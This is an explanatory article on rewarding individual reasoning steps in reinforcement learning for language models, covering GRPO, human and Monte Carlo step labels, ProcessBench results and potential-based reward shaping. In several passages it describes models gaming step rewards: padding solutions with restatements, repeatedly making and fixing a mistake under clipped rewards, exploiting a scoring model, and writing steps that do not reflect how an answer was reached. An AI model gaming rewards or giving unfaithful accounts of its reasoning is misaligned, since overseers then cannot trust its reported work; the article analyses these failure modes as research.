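# Rewarding Individual Reasoning Steps in Reinforcement Learning When Only Final Answers Can Be Checked

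## What is a step reward, and why is there usually no ground truth for it?

A step reward is a number that a training procedure assigns to one step of a language model's written reasoning, such as one line of a solution to a mathematics problem. Developers train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, the attempts are scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from checking the final answer, because a computer can compare a number with an answer key or run a program against tests. No comparable check exists for the steps before the answer. Researchers hope that step rewards will speed up learning, by giving the model information about where an attempt went wrong, and make its reasoning sounder, which matters to anyone who reads the steps to decide whether to trust the answer.

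### Training on final answers alone

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. In reinforcement learning, this probability distribution is called the policy, and one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy, is called a rollout. A verifier automatically checks the final answer and returns the outcome reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

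*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large-scale example of training with outcome rewards. Its first model, R1-Zero, had no human-written solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning. For each question, the trainer sampled 16 rollouts. A rule compared the answer with the known one, or a compiler ran the code against test cases, and a second reward covered formatting. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Outcome rewards can therefore make a model's final answers much more accurate without step rewards, and any case for step rewards has to account for this result.

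To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which an earlier paper from the company, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts of the same problem, collects their rewards r₁ to r_G, and computes an advantage for each rollout i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage, which raises the tokens' probabilities if it is positive and lowers them if it is negative. The full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many samples per problem because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other attempts.

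Suppose we ask the policy to add up the integers from 1 to 20 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The multiples of 3 sum to 63 and the multiples of 5 sum to 50, but both sums include 15, so the answer is 63 + 50 − 15 = 98. The policy produces these four rollouts.

| Rollout | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Outcome reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | Multiples of 5 sum to 50 | 15 is in both lists, so subtract it once | 63 + 50 − 15 = 98 | 1 | +1 |
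| B | Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | Multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 20, sum 35 | The lists do not overlap | 63 + 35 = 98 | 1 | +1 |
| C | Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | Multiples of 5 sum to 50 | 15 is in both lists, so subtract it once | 63 + 50 − 15 = 88 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | Multiples of 5 sum to 50 | Nothing is counted twice | 63 + 50 = 113 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is ½ and each reward lies ½ away from it, so the standard deviation is also ½ and the advantages are +1 and −1. (Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives ±0.87 instead.) Rollout B leaves 15 out of the multiples of 5 and then does not account for 15 being a multiple of both numbers. The two mistakes cancel, so B earns the same reward as A. Rollout C is correct until an error in its last subtraction, but the update penalizes all four of its steps.

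Suppose that rollouts which share a step also word it identically, so that we can add up the pushes on each step. The correct second step appears in A, C and D, so it gets one push up and two down. The incorrect second step appears only in B and gets one push up. On this group, the update makes the policy less likely to list the multiples of 5 correctly.

Some of this is noise, because one group is a small sample. Over many groups, an outcome reward credits a step according to how often attempts containing it reach the right answer, compared with the alternatives. If listing the multiples correctly usually leads to 98, the reward will eventually favor the correct list. But more data does not fix B's case. A policy that drops 15 and then reliably skips the overlap will reach 98 every time, and the outcome reward will keep reinforcing this. Models do produce solutions of this kind. *Solving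 math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes one that reached the correct total of 12 face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

A second weakness of outcome rewards is that they provide no training signal when every rollout in a group gets the same reward. If all four rollouts had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The same would happen if all four had succeeded. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. With k correct rollouts out of G, the GRPO update from one problem equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct rollouts and the average direction that favours the incorrect ones. This multiplier reaches its maximum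 of ½ when the group is evenly split and is zero when the group is unanimous, meaning all correct or all incorrect. A policy that solves a problem with probability p produces a unanimous group with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G, which is about 66% for a 5% success rate and a group size of eight. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 Big-Math problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous overall.

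All-right groups do little harm, since the policy can already solve those problems. All-wrong groups do more harm, and *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports how common they are for two Qwen2.5-Instruct models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 45.6% of problems yielded no correct rollout for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. On the harder DAPO-MATH set, the figures were 82.9% and 79.2%. One pass of GRPO training over the data lowered them only slightly, to between 77% and 79% on DAPO-MATH. An all-wrong group can easily contain a rollout like C, with three sound steps and one slip, but the policy learns nothing from it under outcome-only training.

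### What changes when each step has a score

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that uses step rewards. A scoring model rates every step of every rollout, and the trainer normalises those scores by their mean and standard deviation across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

A perfect judge would give 1 to each step before the first mistake and 0 to every step from the mistake onwards. Rollout A would score 1, 1, 1, 1; B 1, 0, 0, 0; C 1, 1, 1, 0; and D 1, 1, 0, 0. After normalisation, a good step gets +0.77 and a bad one −1.29. For the second step, the advantages are +2.32 in A, −3.87 in B, +0.26 in C and −1.81 in D. The correct list of multiples now gets a net push of +0.77 and the list that omits 15 gets −3.87, the reverse of what the outcome reward did. C and D would produce a signal even if they were the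 only rollouts in the group. The credit is still imperfect, because C's third step is sound but gets −0.52 when the mistake after it is included in the sum.

So far, we have assumed a judge who supplies the 1s and 0s. In a real training run, someone must first decide what those numbers mean, and then a person or a program must assign them.

### What a good step might mean

Researchers use at least four standards for a good step, and they come apart even in the small example.

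The most familiar criterion is validity. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) defines a valid step as one without errors, which in practice means either that it follows from the earlier steps or that its calculation is correct. These two readings give different results for D's last line, because the sum 63 + 50 = 113 is correct arithmetic but rests on a false premise.

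A step is useful if it helps to reach the correct answer. One common measure of usefulness is the probability of finishing correctly from that point, which researchers can estimate with only an answer key by sampling many continuations and counting the correct ones. B's second step may score very well on this measure, since a policy that has left out 15 only needs to add the two sums to get 98. A step noting that 63 is odd would be valid but useless. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, divides step-scoring models into those that predict whether a step is correct and those that predict whether it is likely to lead to a correct answer. Both kinds are called process reward models.

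A step is faithful to the evidence if the text or facts given to the model support it. Lee and Hockenmaier call this groundedness. The sum involves little evidence to misuse, though a rollout that added integers up to 30 would fail the test. Groundedness matters more when a model answers from retrieved documents. In their example, a step states that the drummer Buddy Rich was born in Chicago, but the document gives his birthplace as New York. The rest of the argument may still follow logically from the false statement.

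Faithfulness to computation is the degree to which the written steps reflect what actually led the model to its answer. Suppose a policy had memorised 98 from its training data and then wrote out rollout A. Every step would be valid, useful and grounded in the question, but the answer would not have come from those steps. Rollout B could likewise contain two lucky mistakes or a derivation bent to fit a number the model already had, and we can't tell which from the text alone. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes with it. If someone edits A's third step to subtract 5, a model that depends on its written steps should answer 108.

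Lee and Hockenmaier point out that the literature uses "faithfulness" both for consistency with the question and earlier steps and for an accurate account of the model's internal process. Rewarding one does not ensure the other. A judge who reads only the question and the solution can assess validity and grounding but cannot see the model's computation. Uesato and colleagues warned at the start of the field that written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations.

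### Human labels and their limits

People are the obvious source of step rewards. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of rewarding process and rewarding outcomes, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if its information was incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The annotators produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Models trained on final answers alone had nearly the same final-answer error rate as models trained to imitate human-written solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), but they made more mistakes in their reasoning steps.

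Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scaled the method up at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. They used it to train a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. Choosing among many candidate solutions to each of 500 held-out problems, the PRM picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, more often than majority voting or a reward model trained on final answers. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is good evidence that step labels help to rank finished solutions but only indirect evidence about using the scores as a training target.

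PRM800K also shows how much a label depends on the instructions given to labellers, who could mark a step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution, so the positive label combines validity with usefulness. Because the researchers preferred to show labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer. The data therefore contains few solutions like B, where a step label would add most to the outcome check.

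Collecting such labels is expensive. Only 21 of 91 candidate annotators passed DeepMind's qualification test, and the researchers later discarded the work of four of them. OpenAI required 75% agreement with its own researchers' labels on a screening test. It found human labelling too costly for controlled comparisons at scale, so it used a large PRM in place of human labellers for those. Even so, *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are incorrect.

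It is also unclear what counts as one step. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by training their model to put each step on its own line. Other researchers split the text at sentences or blank lines, and Lee and Hockenmaier warn that the resulting pieces vary in size with the format of a model's training data. Where the text is split can change the score. If B's second step is split into a list (5, 10, 20) and a sum (35), the sum is a correct addition, so B gains a good step without any change to its text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's team tried PRMs early in the R1 project and dropped them, partly because reasoning outside narrow domains does not divide neatly into small steps, and partly because the team had no easy way to tell whether a given step was right. The team also expected the policy to exploit the scoring model.

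Even careful judges disagree about errors, especially when the final answer is right. When two of DeepMind's annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, they agreed 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect). When they judged whether the whole reasoning behind a correct answer was sound, they still agreed 87% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.34. Most of those solutions were sound, so two raters would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually has a clear-cut mistake behind it, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. Human labels are therefore least dependable for solutions with correct answers, where checking the final answer cannot reveal flawed reasoning.

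The disagreement also occurs outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) audited labels for a system that answers questions by searching documents, and reports a kappa of 0.82 on answer steps and 0.12 on intermediate reasoning steps. For the reasoning steps, the judge had to decide whether each one added "new useful information". The 0.12 is a rough estimate because reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

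Formal proof checkers remove some of this subjectivity but introduce other problems. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier whose labels come from translating each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Those labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a standard test of finding the first error, counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution, so a true but unjustified step is an error in LeanPRM's labels but acceptable in ProcessBench. The developers think this difference explains most of their verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, though they have not tested the explanation directly. The translation can also fail. In one of their examples, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean version cites the relevant lemma in a form that the installed library does not accept,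 so the labelling procedure records a misapplied theorem.

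## How can a final-answer check be turned into labels for single steps?

An answer key is enough to estimate how useful a step is, because a model can finish the solution many times from that step and each final answer can be checked. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps this way, without human annotators. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so the labels indicate whether a step is valid only to the extent that valid steps lead to correct answers and invalid steps do not.

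### Labelling a step by its continuations

A Monte Carlo method can label each step of a solution by using random samples to estimate a language model's chance of reaching the right answer from that step. For the third step, the model, called the completer, receives the problem and the first three steps and writes N continuations, each ending in a final answer. The verifier checks all N answers. The hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach it.

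The table applies the method to rollouts D and B from the earlier example, where the correct answer is 98. The counts are invented and use N = 8. Nothing follows the last step, so its label is the outcome reward.

| Solution cut after | Is this step sound? | Correct continuations | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
| D2: Multiples of 5 sum to 50 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.875 |
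| D3: Nothing is counted twice | No | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| D4: 63 + 50 = 113 | No | Answer wrong | 0 | 0 |
| B2: Multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 20, sum 35 | No | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B3: The lists do not overlap | No | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| B4: 63 + 35 = 98 | No | Answer right | 1 | 1 |

D's third step is false, but one continuation subtracts 15 anyway, so the step gets a hard label of 1 and the first error appears to be in step 4. In B, a completer that continues from the shortened list reaches 98 without repairing anything, so every step gets a hard label of 1. Soft labels work better on D, where the drop from 0.875 to 0.125 marks the false step, but they hardly help with B.

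Math-Shepherd applied the method on a large scale. It sampled 15 solutions per training problem from each of two models and used Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, to write eight continuations after every step. It labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, then trained a PRM to predict the hard labels from the text, so the trained PRM can score a step without any continuations. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on final answers reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Accuracy here counts only final answers, so the gains don't show whether the steps became sounder.

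### How noisy are eight samples?

Suppose the completer's true chance of success after some step is p. All N continuations fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the hard label is 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and N = 8, this probability is about 0.57. The soft label equals p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N).

| True success rate p | Chance that the hard label is 1 (N = 8) | Standard error of the soft label (N = 8) |
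|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.18 |

At p = 0.1, the hard label is mistaken 57% of the time if the step is wrong but the completer recovers from it one time in ten, and 43% of the time if the step is valid but the problem is hard for the completer. Taking more samples makes the second error rarer and the first more common. With 64 continuations, the hard label is 1 with probability 99.9%, which is correct for the valid step but almost guarantees a mistake on the wrong one.

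Wang and colleagues saw signs of this trade-off when they compared hard labels with their own judgments of 160 GSM8K steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 and became less accurate as N increased. They attributed the decline to wrong steps that received positive labels. Soft labels, by contrast, kept getting closer to the human judgments as N increased.

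Small error rates also add up over a solution. If a solution has ten valid steps and the completer succeeds 30% of the time after each one, each step has a 94% chance of a positive hard label, but all ten get one only 55% of the time. In the other 45% of cases, at least one valid step is labeled incorrect.

Soft labels become more precise with more sampling, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. At p = 0.5, a standard error of 0.05 requires 100 continuations per step. The noise is worse when a step is rewarded for changing the chance of success, because the difference between two neighbouring soft labels has a standard error of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and N = 8.

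### Finding the first error with fewer samples

Labelling every step takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 continuations at N = 8. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this computation with OmegaPRM, an algorithm developed at Google. OmegaPRM uses an observation by Lightman and colleagues that labels up to the first error are enough to train a PRM, so it only has to find the first error in a solution with a wrong final answer.

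OmegaPRM finds the first wrong step by binary search. The completer writes k continuations from the midpoint of the solution. If any of them reaches the correct answer, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If all of them fail, it searches the first half. It repeats this on the half that remains. For a solution with M steps, the search needs about k log₂ M continuations, compared with kM for checking every step. Luo and colleagues divided their solutions into roughly 16 pieces, which at k = 8 means 32 continuations instead of 128.

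The search would be exact if the hard labels were always right, as Luo and colleagues assume when they derive it. One mistaken label can send the search into the wrong half, and it never returns to the other. On rollout D, the algorithm would find successes after step 2, then the one lucky success after step 3, and place the error in step 4. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) later refines the search, further reducing the number of cuts by starting at a point that depends on the problem's difficulty, but it relies on the same kind of label.

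Luo and colleagues report an efficiency gain much larger than fourfold. With the same amount of compute, labelling every step produced 200,000 training examples and OmegaPRM produced 15 million, or 75 times as many. Most of that gain must come from the other part of the algorithm, which stores every continuation in a tree and reuses it as a new solution to search. It favours continuations that start from a promising point and still end in a wrong answer, because these contain mistakes that the model could have avoided. Many of the resulting examples share their opening steps, so the larger set probably contains much less than 75 times as much information.

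In the headline result, a Gemini Pro model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% when a vote among 64 solutions was weighted by the PRM's scores. An unweighted majority vote reached 67.2%, so the PRM added about two percentage points.

### ProcessBench and its F1 score

Choosing among finished solutions is a weak test of step labels, because a PRM can do it well by predicting whether the final answer is correct. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from Alibaba, is a more direct test. A model is given a problem and a solution, and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions from twelve open models to problems in GSM8K, MATH and two harder competition sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

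The task stops at the first error because the status of later steps is unclear, as with D's last line. To handle this, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines correctness for the whole solution so far. Once a partial solution contains an error, every extension of it does too.

Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions with the help of reference solutions. Three experts had to agree on the same position. If the first three did not, Zheng and colleagues added up to two more, and they dropped the solution if there were still no three who agreed. They discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation, so the benchmark probably underrepresents the cases that are hardest to judge.

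For each of the four problem sets, the score combines two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step (a_error), and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes as sound (a_correct). The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × a_error × a_correct / (a_error + a_correct)

This F1 differs from the usual one, which combines precision and recall. A model that approves every solution has an accuracy of 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones, so its F1 is 0. The Math-Shepherd PRM found the first error in 14.2% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and passed 73.0% of sound ones, for an F1 of 23.8. Its average F1 over the four sets was 31.5. For comparison, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) estimates that someone who knew a solution was flawed could use step position alone to find the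 first error 19% to 23% of the time on GSM8K, MATH and Omni-MATH.

### Where Monte Carlo labels go wrong

Extra sampling cannot remove the gap between a completer's chance of success after a step and the step's validity. A wrong step gets too much credit when the completer corrects it, or when it leads to the right answer by luck. Luck matters more on hard problems. In ProcessBench, experts found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with right answers and 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers. A Monte Carlo labeller counts all of these flawed solutions as successes.

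A valid step gets too little credit when the completer cannot finish the problem, and an invalid step gets too much when the completer recovers from the mistake. Both errors depend on the completer, although the step's validity does not. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, ran four completers of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the ProcessBench solutions and compared the first error according to the hard labels with the experts' choice. Labels that marked the first error too early were concentrated on problems the completer rarely solved. With the stronger Qwen completer, labels that marked it too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved, where it could recover from a mistake for a few steps before failing.

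Using a stronger completer therefore does not reliably solve the problem. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with the human labels in part of PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. The 32-billion-parameter completer reached 63.1%, less than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. Wang and colleagues' 86% came from a small sample of grade-school problems, and it looks like a poor guide to harder mathematics.

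Both groups also propose corrections. Ding and colleagues divide the soft label by the completer's overall success rate on the problem and cap the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem 30% of the time both from scratch and after a given step, the corrected label is 1, so the step is not penalized for the problem's difficulty. They also use soft labels for the last two steps before the apparent error, where the true error often lies. PRMs trained this way reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench.

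Xie and colleagues target repairs instead. They use a second model to find successful continuations that explicitly revise the step under test, and they count these as failures. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%, depending on the completer and the judge. A PRM scored 30.4 on ProcessBench when trained on the uncorrected labels and 44.3 when trained on the corrected ones. Further rounds, in which the PRM replaced labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, raised the score to 57.4. The correction would not help with rollout B, because a continuation that reaches 98 from the shortened list does not revise the earlier mistake.

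### Monte Carlo, model and human labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the main sources of labels directly. They were trying to build a PRM at Alibaba with Monte Carlo labels and found it poor at locating errors. So they trained the same kind of model on four sets of labels: the public Math-Shepherd data, their own Monte Carlo labels, the verdicts of a model judge on the same solutions, and PRM800K. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model which they prompted to check each step. (In a variant of this approach, as in *ScalePRM* (2025), several model verifiers vote and no answer key is necessary.)

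| Source of labels | Training samples | Accuracy when choosing the best of 8 solutions | ProcessBench F1, average | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo (Alibaba data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge (Alibaba data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

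Leaving aside the one trained on Math-Shepherd data, the PRMs rank in the opposite order on ProcessBench from when they pick one of eight solutions. This makes sense if a model trained on Monte Carlo labels learns to predict right answers, since the selection test counts only right answers. It also helps explain why Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM both beat PRM800K in their developers' own experiments, which scored the PRMs mainly by final-answer accuracy. The differences in selection accuracy are small, though, and none of the four PRMs beat a plain majority vote (66.2%).

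Each F1 score combines a model's accuracy on flawed solutions with its accuracy on error-free ones. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Alibaba's Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 12.1% of flawed solutions and wrongly reported an error in 45.6% of error-free ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels wrongly reported an error in only 4.6% of error-free solutions, but it still found the first error in only 22.3% of flawed ones.

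The comparison between Monte Carlo and the judge is fair because both labelled the same solutions. The human row is harder to interpret because PRM800K has different problems and solutions, fewer examples, and its own labelling mistakes. PRM800K still did best, including on problems much harder than the MATH problems it covers, which is fairly strong evidence for the value of direct labels.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources of labels. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data survived, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. A rough calculation suggests why agreement is informative. Suppose each source finds the right position 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and a mistake is equally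 likely to land on any of five wrong positions. They would agree on about 39% of solutions, and 92% of those agreements would be correct. Real mistakes are less independent. Both sources can miss a subtle error in a solution that reaches the right answer, which leaves the faulty step in the data labeled as correct.

The filter also affects the choice between hard and soft labels. There was little difference between them on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels were clearly better on the 1.5 million that remained after filtering. Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label of 0.4 on a valid step only blurs the distinction. Luo and colleagues found the opposite on a small test set of their own, where a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, against 63.3% with hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no real difference. Neither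 kind is always better, but hard labels seem to work better once filtering has removed the worst mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one successful continuation for a positive label, but performance fell as the threshold rose. At p = 0.1, requiring two successes out of eight instead of one cuts the chance of a positive label from 57% to 19%. This would filter out many repaired steps, but presumably the stricter rule also rejected too many valid steps on hard problems.

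The final models, trained on the filtered data with hard labels, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The judge that helped label the data scored 61.2, even with a majority vote over eight attempts. The models also did better on solutions like rollout B, which reach the right answer through a wrong step. The 7-billion model found the error in 53.9% of these cases and the 72-billion model in 58.1%, compared with 13.9% for the Math-Shepherd PRM and 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. Even the best PRM in the comparison missed or misplaced the error in about two out of five cases.

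If each score is the probability that a step is valid, it is reasonable to rate a whole solution by multiplying the scores or taking the lowest. But Monte Carlo scores all estimate the chance of ending with the right answer, so multiplying them counts the same doubt many times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score alone worked better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. They also found that several public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so in practice those PRMs were largely scoring the answer.

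### Results since then

Specialised PRMs' top scores on ProcessBench have improved little since January 2025. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that assesses each step using the steps that follow it and its own verdicts on earlier steps. Later steps can show that an apparent mistake was a detour that the solution then corrected. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8 in November 2026 and the 4-billion version 74.3, which are strong results for their size but below the 78.3 of Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found an Alibaba PRM strongest overall, and attributes this to the model's large supply of step labels.

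General reasoning models do better. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, has the highest score in the GPRM comparison, at 87.9. The comparison includes no frontier model from 2026, so that score is best read as a lower bound for current models.

Harder tests separate the two kinds of model more sharply. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which require open-ended answers such as proofs. Human experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, rejecting any that relied on an insufficiently justified claim. On the first-error task, GPT-5 scored 69.7, while the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench. The weaker verifiers mostly failed by approving nearly every step. Part of the PRM's drop may be due to the stricter standard, since a Monte Carlo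 label doesn't show whether a true claim has been justified.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier for whole proofs that checks each proof in eight independent passes and accepts it only if every pass finds it correct. The verifier scored 82.1 on the benchmark's own version of F1, well above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. This score cannot be compared with the first-error results because it measures verdicts on whole proofs, which do not identify the faulty step.

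## Can a step be paid for how much it raises the chance of a correct answer?

The soft labels described above estimate a model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point in a solution. Call this chance V. A trainer could pay each step the value of V after it, or pay only for the change in V that the step makes. The change is the progress reward:

rₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

V₀ is the chance of a correct answer before the first step. After the last step, V is the outcome reward, 1 or 0. The table applies this to rollouts B and D, using the invented counts from before and assuming V₀ = 0.75.

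| Step | V before | V after | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1: Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| B2: Multiples of 5 are 5, 10 and 20, sum 35 | 0.875 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| B3: The lists do not overlap | 0.75 | 1 | +0.25 |
| B4: 63 + 35 = 98 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D1: Multiples of 3 sum to 63 | 0.75 | 0.875 | +0.125 |
| D2: Multiples of 5 sum to 50 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 |
| D3: Nothing is counted twice | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
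| D4: 63 + 50 = 113 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 |

Progress rewards give D's false third step most of the penalty for the wrong answer, whereas outcome-only GRPO gave all four of D's steps the same −1. They can also provide a signal when every answer in the group is wrong, as long as some of the continuations used to estimate V succeed.

### Why padding earns nothing

When we add up the progress rewards of a rollout, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

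(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀

B's rewards total 0.25 and D's total −0.75, regardless of how many steps each contains. Splitting a step in two divides its reward between the halves. Restating the problem doesn't change V, so it earns nothing.

If each step were instead rewarded with V itself, D would total 0.875 + 0.875 + 0.125 + 0 = 1.875, and each restatement inserted after its second step would add another 0.875. With three restatements, D would total 4.5. Rollout A, which is correct throughout, has four steps and so cannot total more than 4.

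The rewards telescope even when the estimates of V are inaccurate, as long as the same estimate is used after one step and before the next. If eight lucky continuations make V₂ too high, step 2 gets too much reward and step 3 gets too little by the same amount.

### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general version of this result in 1999, long before anyone applied it to language models. Suppose that an agent moves from state s to state s′, and that a designer adds a bonus of the form

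F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount applied to future rewards and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. The theorem states that this bonus never changes which policies are best. It also has a converse: for any bonus that cannot be written in this form, there is some environment in which it does change the best policy.

The potential must be zero when the task ends. If we set γ = 1 and use V as the potential everywhere else, the outcome reward plus the shaping bonus equals the progress reward defined above. A policy that maximises the expected sum of progress rewards therefore also maximises its chance of a correct answer.

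The guarantee applies to policies that maximise an expected sum, and practical training departs from this in several ways. One is group normalisation, which makes length matter again. If we normalise the step rewards of B and D together, as *DeepSeekMath* does, their mean is −0.0625 and their standard deviation is 0.29, so a step that changes nothing gets +0.22. Padding is therefore rewarded when the group does worse than V₀ predicts and penalised when it does better.

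Clipping can also stop the terms from cancelling. If a trainer replaces negative rewards with zero, a policy could repeatedly make D's mistake and correct it, gaining 0.75 each time. GRPO uses another kind of clipping, which stops a token's probability from moving too far in one update. It acts on each token separately, so it can remove a positive contribution and leave the matching negative one.

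Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed potential, but the policy's V changes with every update. Rewards within a rollout still telescope if a single version of V scores all its steps. If the trainer mixes old and new estimates, a step can earn a reward for an improvement that came from training.

### Progress under the policy's own V

When V is the value function of the policy being trained, the progress reward is the step's advantage, which is how much higher the policy's chance of a correct answer is after this step than after the average step it might have taken. Outcome-only training already estimates this advantage, but very noisily.

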